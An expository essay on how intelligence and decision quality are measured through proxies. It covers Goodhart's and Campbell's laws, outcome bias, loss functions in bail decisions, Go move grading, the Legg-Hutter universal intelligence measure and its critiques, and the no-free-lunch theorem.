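# Proxy measures of intelligence and the problem of defining "better choices"

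## What it means to measure intelligence by the quality of choices

Intelligence, in one common sense, is skill at choosing. If two people have the same money, information and time, the more intelligent one will usually make better use of them. Economists and AI researchers have worked with some version of this idea, and it appeals to people who want to compare agents as different as a chess program and a company. The quality of a choice is hard to observe, so people measure a proxy instead, such as a test score, income, or the survival of a firm or species. How far to trust a proxy depends partly on how closely it tracks the quality of choices, and partly on whether anyone has defined what makes one choice better than another. People often leave this undefined without noticing.

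### An agent and its objectives

The version most familiar in AI research comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) describes intelligence as the ability to act successfully. On this view, thinking correctly and learning quickly matter because they help an agent choose actions likely to achieve its objectives. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, robot, corporation or thermostat. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) similarly defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that "its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives".

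The word "expected" in Russell's definition means that a choice is judged by what it was likely to bring, not by how it turned out. A man who stakes his savings on one number at roulette makes a bad choice even if he wins.

Russell traces this way of thinking back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty: average the values of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and pick the action with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli, in the eighteenth, replaced money in that sum with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person who gets it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then showed in the twentieth century that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one can treat the agent as though it had a number for every outcome and chose the action with the highest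 expected number. (One of the conditions is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.) A rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is goes by the name of a utility function. For an action *a*, the sum is:

expected utility of *a* = the total, over all outcomes *o*, of (probability of *o* given *a*) × (utility of *o*)

A traveller can take one of two roads to the airport. The motorway gets her there early nine times in ten, but the tenth time she misses her flight. The back road always gets her there with minutes to spare. If she scores arriving early at 10, arriving just in time at 8 and missing the flight at 0, the motorway is the better choice, with an expected score of 9 against 8. Her brother is travelling to a funeral and scores a missed flight at −40, but his other scores are the same as hers. The motorway's expected score is then only 5, so the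 back road is better for him. The two travellers rank the outcomes in the same order and agree on every probability, but their better choices differ because missing the flight is much worse for him.

So an observer who wants to score the traveller's decision has to know which roads were open to her, what each was likely to lead to, and how good each result would be, on a scale that shows how much better one result is than another as well as how they rank. The observer also has to know whose preferences the scale reflects, because a taxi driver paid by the mile would rate the same two roads differently again.

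Russell's definition judges an agent's choices by the agent's own objectives. McCarty (2021), in *tracking an unattributed quotation*, reproduces a passage from Russell's first Reith Lecture that applies the definition to people, referring to "our actions" and "our objectives". Applying it to machines is less simple because, as Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times, machines have no objectives of their own and people have to supply them. In the same piece, he called machines *beneficial* to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. A route planner instructed to minimise distance may achieve that objective flawlessly but still do harm, judged by our objectives, if it sends every lorry in the county past a primary school.

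Not everyone accepts that split. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay about a podcast debate on AI risk, reports an objection from Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. Mitchell in effect includes some grasp of the instructor's wishes in the meaning of "intelligent", while Russell uses the word for skill at pursuing any objective. Ordinary usage gives Mitchell some support, since people call a literal-minded assistant stupid. For measurement, though, Russell's usage has the advantage of separating how capable a system is from whether its goal is good.

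Even when the goal is agreed, the best action can be too hard to compute. Russell points out that nobody can compute the utility-maximising move in chess, although a chessboard is a tiny and fully visible piece of the world. If intelligence meant always choosing the best action, nothing would qualify. He therefore proposes bounded optimality, which compares whole programs instead of single actions. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, and the standard is the program in that set, or the small group of equivalent ones, that does best on average across a given class of environments. Anyone measuring intelligence this way must first specify the machine's resources and the class of environments, as well as the objective.

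### Test scores and education

School examinations are a familiar case of measuring one thing to learn about another. A ministry of education wants children to read with understanding, to reason and to know something about the world. That is its **target**, the thing it wants to measure or achieve. The ministry cannot observe each of four million children closely, so it sets an examination and uses the marks as a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for the target. In doing so it has also **operationalised** education, which means that it has defined a concept by a procedure that measures it. For official purposes, an educated child is now one who scores above a certain mark on the examination.

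The philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* opens with this same pair, alongside step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Such a proxy usually leaves something out, as exams do with curiosity, which none of them measures very well. It may also cover the right subjects but weight them wrongly, or record something that merely tends to accompany education, such as attendance. Proxies are still useful because, as Neth grants, they let people make decisions when the thing they value is too complicated to measure. A ministry that refused all proxies would know almost nothing about its schools.

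How well marks work as a proxy depends a good deal on what is at stake. A teacher who sets a quiz to find out what the class has missed has little reason to raise the scores for their own sake, but gains one if the school's budget depends on them. **Optimisation pressure** is how hard a person, an institution or an algorithm pushes to raise a score. The literature on how it affects proxies began with central banks.

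### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a monetary economist. In a memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) says the Bank assigned him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people would want to hold. The estimates he and his colleagues published in 1970 suggested a fairly stable relationship. The Bank then used this work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that if the relationship held, it could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

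The relationship did not hold after the new regime came in during 1971. Over the next two years, bank lending and broad money (the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime itself. The banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it back. Over the same period, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, stayed stable.

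Something similar happened in other developed countries, and Goodhart noticed that the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote", saying that when a government relies on a past statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own reference entry, gives the slightly softer wording in circulation, that such a regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes.

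This evidence is only suggestive. According to the entry, the oil shock and the property boom of those years would have disturbed monetary relationships anyway, and the remark rested on limited observation without deeper analysis. The evidence has force because the chosen measures fared worse than the ones nobody was using to guide policy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, clarifies that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations. These regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a policy that relies on them may change those institutions. Another mechanism, according to the entry, is that authorities that have announced a goal want to be able to claim success, so they may look away when they see others manipulating the figures.

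Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart noted it independently later. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, also say that Campbell arguably came first.

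In one of Campbell's examples, an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how far each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that tests might well be good indicators of achievement where teachers are aiming at general competence, but that they lose this value once the score becomes the aim.

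Goodhart's original remark was about a relationship that stops holding, so that the central bank loses information. Campbell's law adds that the activity itself is damaged. For example, a child who spends an hour memorising answers could have spent it learning to read. When raising the proxy lowers the target in this way, the result is called **proxy failure**. Neth also uses this term, and there is now a mathematical treatment of proxy failure.

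The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. She was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities, and she cited and reworded Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was discussing examination performance at that point. As universities increasingly expected their students to earn an upper second-class degree, the degree became a less useful measure of any individual student.

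Strathern uses "target" to mean a number that people have orders to hit, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the school example, where the target was education itself. In the terms of that example, her point is that a proxy tends to stop being a good proxy once people push to raise it. This doesn't always happen. A thermostat uses a thermometer reading to control a boiler, and the reading remains a good measure of the room's temperature because the boiler can change it only by warming the room. But a landlord who must prove to an inspector that a flat's heating works might raise the reading by hanging the thermometer over the radiator instead of warming the flat.

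### A bad thermometer and a contest without a judge

Suppose nobody is cheating, but the thermometer reads 23 degrees when the air is at 21. This is a **measurement problem**, meaning that the target is settled but the proxy measures it imperfectly. The owner can put the thermometer in melting ice, see that it reads 2 degrees instead of 0, and subtract 2 from later readings.

A village fair that offers a prize for the best meal, with no agreed judge or rules, has a different problem. One cook brings a rich beef stew, another brings a lentil dish that cost a tenth as much, and a third brings a meal made for a diabetic neighbour. The organisers could recruit a hundred tasters and publish the average score to two decimal places. They would still have no grounds for calling that number the right one, because by averaging the scores they would be assuming that only flavour matters, not cost or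 health, and that every palate counts equally. This is a **specification problem**, in which nobody has settled what the target is, so there is nothing yet for a proxy to capture.

We can tell the two apart by asking what could show that the score is wrong. Ice can show that a thermometer is wrong, but nothing can show that a meal's score is wrong until someone says what "best" means and who decides. Even after the organisers specify that three named judges will score flavour alone, ordinary measurement problems remain, since the judges will be too full to taste much by the ninth plate.

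One way to try to avoid both problems is to define the target as the score itself. The Texarkana contractors did this when they argued that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on one particular test, and that they had improved them. Their argument is hard to fault as a matter of definition, but Campbell reports that the episode was generally considered a scandal. That reaction is decent evidence that people had a target in mind beyond the test, even if none of them could have fully described it.

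Being unable to write a goal down is therefore different from not having one, but AI researchers sometimes use "specify" for both. When Russell warns that people will almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly, he is partly describing a gap between what someone wants and what they put into the machine. That gap would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing. Neth says explicitly that the model he examines assumes there is a correct way to trade one good against another, including between different people, and proxy failure still arises in it. Even a perfect cure for proxy failure would not solve the problem in the village fair example.

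The usual proxies for intelligence can suffer from both problems at once. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A system may do well because it met the answers in training, which is a measurement problem, but someone also had to decide how many of the tasks should test memory and how many planning. Russell argued in 2022 that no single scale of intelligence could fit AI, because a search engine remembers very well and cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well and cannot remember. Today's general-purpose models do some of each, so his examples are dated, but whoever adds up the marks must still choose the weights, and running the tests more carefully doesn't settle that choice. Income reflects luck and inheritance as well as good judgement, and using it to measure good choices also assumes a view of what choices are for. Survival can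 depend on luck too, since a species may outlast its rivals because a meteorite fell somewhere else. Even without luck, one would still have to explain why lasting longest is the right goal. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, tried to avoid picking any one goal by defining intelligence as performance across a vast range of them, but someone must still decide how much each goal should count.

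## Judging a single decision: which outcomes count, and how much

An assessor needs weights even to grade one decision by one person. The assessor must decide whether to grade the result or the reasoning behind it, how long to wait before counting results, and how much worse one mistake is than another.

### A good bet that loses

A man can have $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. He takes the gamble and gets nothing. The gamble pays $240 on average, so he chose well if he values money roughly in proportion to the amount and can afford to lose.

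Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of gambles and medical decisions, along with their outcomes. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated one man's decision to gamble at 7.5 when they read that he had won and at −6.5 when they read that he had lost. Across five studies, Baron and Hershey found the same tendency, called outcome bias, in ratings of the decision-maker's thinking or competence, or in people's willingness to let him decide for them. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, point out that the bias works in both directions, since people also give credit for foolish decisions that end well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of the 1988 experiments, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications,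 lists the replication as successful.

Judging by results is sometimes reasonable. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can't assess a surgeon's skill directly, but can learn something about it from the death rate among the surgeon's patients. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by making sure the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the loss gave them no new evidence about his thinking. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) later examined when such judgements are justified.

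A single result is a poor proxy for the quality of a choice, but the results of many similar choices are a fairly good one. The sound gamble loses one time in five, but over a hundred such choices the gambler has a better than 99 per cent chance of finishing ahead of someone who always takes the $200.

The alternative is to grade the reasoning by what a sensible person could have expected at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for people who receive advice from an AI system. It compares the person's average score with the score an ideally rational decision-maker could expect from the same information. Grading the reasoning removes luck from the assessment, but the assessor must still put a value on every outcome that might have happened, as with the traveller's two roads.

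### When to stop counting

Suppose that detaining a hundred people before trial prevents ten crimes. Some of them lose their jobs while in custody, and as a result the group commits fifteen more crimes over the following two years than it otherwise would have. An assessor who stops counting on the day of the trial finds ten fewer crimes, while one who counts for another two years finds a net increase of five. Both counts are correct, and they differ only because they cover different periods. The figures are invented, but any decision with delayed effects raises the same difficulty.

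Waiting longer is not automatically better, because after ten years so much else has happened to the hundred people that nobody could say with confidence which crimes the detention caused. The assessor must also decide whether a crime ten years away counts as much as one next week. Better records would help trace causes, but they would not settle this second question.

### The price of one error in terms of another

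Suppose 1,000 defendants are awaiting trial, and 200 of them would reoffend if released. A judge releases 100 of those 200 and needlessly detains 50 of the other 800. An algorithm deciding the same cases releases only 50 of the 200 but needlessly detains 150 of the other 800.

| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, released | 100 | 50 |
| Would reoffend, detained | 100 | 150 |
| Would not reoffend, detained | 50 | 150 |
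| Would not reoffend, released | 750 | 650 |

The judge makes 150 mistakes and the algorithm makes 200, so a simple count favours the judge. But a simple count treats releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime as exactly as bad as jailing someone who would have done no harm. To drop that assumption, the assessor needs a **loss function**, a rule that gives each kind of error a cost. Let a needless detention cost 1 and a wrongful release cost *w*. The totals are then:

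judge's loss = 100*w* + 50

algorithm's loss = 50*w* + 150

If *w* is 1, the judge's loss is 150 and the algorithm's is 200. If *w* is 5, the judge's loss is 550 and the algorithm's is only 400. The losses are equal, at 250, when *w* is 2, so the judge is better at lower values of *w* and the algorithm is better at higher ones. Only the ratio between the weights given to a detention and a release affects this ranking. As Neth notes, a utility function is normally unique only up to a change of scale and starting point, so weighting a detention at 10 and a release at 10*w* would not change the ranking.

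The data do establish where the switch occurs. Replacing the judge with the algorithm prevents 50 crimes and adds 100 needless detentions, or two for every crime prevented. A larger study could estimate that ratio more precisely, but it could not show whether preventing one crime justifies two needless detentions, and people disagree about that. An economist might try to derive *w* by adding up victims' losses and prisoners' lost wages. That would account for part of the harm, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a month of lost freedom or a month of fear.

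Some comparisons don't require a value for *w*. A second algorithm that wrongly released 40 people and needlessly detained 120 would beat the first at any positive *w*, because it would make fewer errors of both kinds. It would beat the judge only if *w* exceeds about 1.2. Better prediction widens the range of values for which the algorithm beats the judge, but that comparison still requires choosing a value for *w*.

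A single *w* is a simplification, since it weights shoplifting and assault equally. Guo and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that count how often people wrongly accept or reject an AI system's advice. A plain count scores every wrong choice between two advisers the same, even when both were about equally likely to be right and the choice made little difference. Guo and colleagues therefore measure errors by how much payoff the person lost.

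### A bail trial in Wisconsin

In a real court, nobody knows which defendants would reoffend. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare decision-makers without knowing this. The researchers applied it to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 per cent of those enrolled, and the researchers present it as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final result.

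The main obstacle is that when the judge demands bail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation partly solves this. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees the scores only for the second. The judge releases 600 people in the first group who then stay out of trouble, and 620 in the second. Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so the judge must have demanded needless bail from about 20 fewer people in the second group. The researchers can count new arrests among released people directly. They can therefore estimate how the scores change both kinds of error without knowing the total number of needless bail decisions.

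This reasoning requires that the scores affect arrested people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for instance, the judge told people about their scores and they behaved differently as a result.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm acting alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case by itself. If it would have released someone from whom the judge demanded bail, the outcome of that release is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range that must contain the true difference between the two. The range is narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often.

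They found that the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but neither kind of error changed significantly. The algorithm alone would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. The two generally did not differ significantly in how often they released someone who was then arrested again. The team also gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model that newer models have since surpassed, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

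How far these results favour the judge depends on the loss function. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a release followed by a new crime at 1 and vary the loss from needless bail, which equals 1/*w* in the terms of the defendant example. The judge does better than the algorithm when the loss from needless bail is at least 1.78, which means when *w* is about 0.56 or less. At higher values of *w*, the data cannot show which does better. The team tested losses from 0.01 to 100 for needless bail and found none at which the data favoured the algorithm.

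This comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the judge or the risk score does better for anyone who thinks a new crime is at least as bad as needless bail. So the abstract's claim that replacing the judge with the risk score gives worse classification is slightly stronger than the overall result for new crime supports. The evidence that the algorithm would lead to more needless bail is much firmer.

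The answer also depends on which outcome counts. An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports separate results for missed court dates and new violent crime. The judge does better on missed court dates when *w* is at most about 0.6, and on violent crime when *w* is at most about 2.9. The violent-crime result is probably more favourable to the judge because violent reoffending occurred in only 5 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for new crime of any kind, so a harsher policy could prevent few violent crimes.

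In the same version, the team describes the formula that turns the algorithm's risk scores into a recommendation. The formula takes account of the jurisdiction's tolerance for misbehaviour, so the advice already includes a judgment about how much different errors matter. Llama 3's instructions were to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high" and bail if the risks of crime or a missed court date were "too high", without defining "too high". Llama 3's harshness may therefore reflect a different implicit *w* as well as weaker prediction, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

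The study's definition of a correct decision is also narrower than the everyday one. It considers what a person would do if released on a signature, but not whether bail would have prevented it. Some people pay the bail, go free and commit a crime anyway. The study counts demanding bail from them as correct, even though bail did not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that removing it would require stronger assumptions. They also leave decisions and outcomes that unfold over time to future work.

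### Go, where winning settles the question

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, and its rules define winning. An assessor doesn't have to choose a *w* or decide how far ahead to look, because the game ends and one side has won. The assessor can still credit good moves in a lost game if they can estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning. Programs that play better than any human now provide such estimates.

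Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, scored 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. For each position, they compared a program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the program's chosen move with its estimate after the human's move. If the program's move leaves the player with a 55 per cent chance and the human's leaves 52, the gap is 3 points. The average gap was 3.49 points, but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the loss. The professionals did not improve much after just watching AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Their improvement came after October 2017, when open-source programs let them see how a program evaluated alternative moves.

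A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used the Go program KataGo to score more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality changed comparatively little until 2016 and then rose markedly. Memorising the program's favourite moves can't explain all of this rise, because quality also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The timing makes the new programs a likely cause, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the professional game.

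KataGo is much stronger than the players it is used to grade, but it isn't perfect, and Shin, Kim and Kim caution that the exact meaning of a program's "win probability" is subtle. A trap that would fail against KataGo might be an excellent choice against a tired opponent, yet the program could give it a lower score. Researchers can investigate such errors without first settling a moral question, either by using a stronger program or by checking KataGo's predictions against the results of human games.

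Even in Go, the rules define only what counts as winning, and a player may want something else. A father teaching his six-year-old might deliberately leave her a stone to capture. KataGo would score that move as a blunder, which it would be if he were trying to win.

### Consistency as the only standard

Perhaps an assessor could avoid choosing any values by asking only whether a person's choices are consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes this test precise with four conditions, in its usual textbook form. First, the agent can compare any two options. Second, its preferences are transitive. Third, if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Fourth, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it values some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B, which rules out treating any outcome as infinitely good or bad.

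This test can catch mistakes. Suppose a judge could prevent one more crime on Monday by needlessly detaining three more people, but declines. On Tuesday the same judge needlessly detains six people to prevent one crime. Reversing both decisions would leave the number of crimes unchanged, with three fewer people needlessly in jail. That is an improvement whatever the value of *w*, as long as needless detention is bad at all. An assessor can therefore criticise the two decisions as a pair without knowing which one was wrong.

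But the test doesn't determine which *w* the judge should use. A judge who always uses 1 passes, and so does one who always uses 50. So does an official who methodically tries to jail as many innocent people as possible. The official's utility function is the number of innocent people detained, which ranks every outcome, contains no cycles and works with probabilities. Consistency is a reasonable requirement for a good decision-maker, but judging by consistency alone would rank this official above a kind judge whose choices are inconsistent.

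The test also depends on how the assessor describes the outcomes, because someone has to decide which differences between them matter before calling the judge inconsistent. Neth observes that a utility function can include concerns such as fairness and justice and can represent many different ethical frameworks. That flexibility makes inconsistency harder to prove. The judge might reply that Tuesday's defendants faced charges of violence and Monday's did not, so the crimes at stake were not equally serious. The two decisions no longer conflict if that difference is relevant, but they still conflict if the only difference is the day of the hearing.

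## Formal measures that leave the goal open

The rules of Go define winning, so nobody has to choose values before grading a move. One way to measure general intelligence with the same advantage is to test an agent on an enormous number of games, each with its own way of winning. An agent that could learn to succeed at almost anything would be useful to both a surgeon and a burglar, who could agree that it was intelligent without agreeing on what it ought to do.

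### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave this idea its best-known mathematical form. They surveyed existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they used a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

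In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for correctly guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and may switch to guessing none or two. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. Testing an agent in many environments therefore also tests it on many goals.

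Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's results:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
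- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

K measures complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. On an intelligence test, 10 would be the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want their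 measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it gets some reward in a great many environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. Legg and Hutter rightly treat this as a measurement problem, presenting the formula as a definition for practical tests to approximate. The weights are harder to deal with because they are part of the definition.

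Deciding how much later rewards should count raises a similar difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid the decision by treating the weighting of later rewards as part of each environment's rewards. How much later rewards count then depends on how much weight each environment gets.

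### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments: a maze, a card game and a warehouse. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze, 0.5 in the card game and 0.1 in the warehouse. Agent B earns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the scores are:

A = 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.5875

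B = 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2875

If the maze takes 3 bits and the warehouse takes 1, the weights are reversed. A then scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.5875, although neither agent has changed.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, since a task that takes one instruction in one programming language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a fixed **reference machine**, an idealised computer that can run any program. They point out that K is nearly independent of this choice. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits.

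Because the formula uses K as an exponent, a constant of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and two bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B. The same ten bits hardly matter for a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that for any environment there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. To favour chess, for example, one can design a machine that runs chess when given the one-bit program "1" and runs any other environment only if the program begins with ten zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have at most 1/1,024. With this machine as the reference, Deep Blue would outrank almost every other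 agent, including those that can learn a thousand other tasks but play chess badly.

Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should count for more at all. Short programs make good answers, he argued, because simple explanations are better. In this measure, though, the programs serve as questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. (He noted that the paper's reviewers had discouraged him from including this point.)

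### Bad universal priors

Hutter himself helped establish the most damaging results. He had earlier devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each a starting probability based on the environment's complexity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score on the measure if both use the same reference machine.

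Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can score close to zero under a different prior. One proof takes the first action AIXI would choose and constructs an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

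Changing AIXI's starting probabilities, or prior, instead can do as much harm. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI is nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI follows it, so it never sees evidence that this belief is false. A bad enough routine makes AIXI score close to the minimum on the original measure. And for any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts the policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

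In the bail example, an algorithm that made fewer errors of both kinds beat its rival whatever the value of *w*. Similarly, we could rank two agents here without choosing weights if one did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments, because for any agent one can write an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. But it can happen in a finite test. For example, an agent that earned 0.95 in the maze, 0.6 in the card game and 0.2 in the warehouse would beat A under any positive weights.

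### Choosing a sensible reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They argued that computation is a basic mathematical idea rather than the product of one culture, and that the rankings from sensible machines would mostly agree. Natural choices of machine had little effect on the order of the simple agents they examined. For highly intelligent agents, they expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect. They suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity to rule out strange machines.

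This is a reasonable reply to the most extreme examples, since nobody would choose a computer that treats chess as a one-bit program except to make Hibbard's point. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require a short translation program between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter note that someone would then have to say which machine counts as ordinary.

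In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) had to choose a reference machine because they wanted a test they could run. They say there is no standard one. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules. They chose a tiny language with eight basic symbols, generated random programs in it and used each program as an environment. They used a random bit to decide whether to reverse the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

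Legg and Veness thought a more complex reference machine should imitate the real world, so that the weight of each challenge would reflect how likely an agent is to meet it. Hibbard similarly concluded that a useful measure depends on how its weights abstract from our world. Weighting tasks by likelihood would make much of the problem factual, but how often a task comes up is not the same as how much it matters. A nurse spends far more time filling in charts than resuscitating patients, so a hospital that weighted the two skills by hours would give too little weight to resuscitation when hiring.

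The proofs show that mathematics alone cannot supply the weights, but different sensible weights may still rank some pairs of agents in the same order. An agent that does much better than another at nearly everything people care to test will rank higher under most weights anyone would propose. For two agents with different strengths, like A and B, the order may depend on the weights chosen.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

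Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible. They rely on the **no-free-lunch theorem**, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns search, which means trying options one at a time to find good ones.

Suppose a cabinet has three drawers, each of which may or may not contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher may open two drawers. She can open them from left to right, or let what she finds in the first decide which one she opens next. Every method finds one coin on average, because the contents of the first drawer don't change the one-in-two chance that each of the others holds a coin.

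Wolpert and Macready proved the same for search problems in general. If every possible problem is equally likely, all methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states informally that a method that beats blind random search on some set of problems must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest. Wolpert notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the ban on repeats corresponds, in machine learning, to testing a program only on examples outside its training set.

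The theorem stops applying once the problems have some structure. If the owner of the cabinet always puts two coins in neighbouring drawers, the middle drawer is certain to hold one. A searcher who opens it and one of the others finds 1.5 coins on average, while someone who opens the two end drawers finds only 1.

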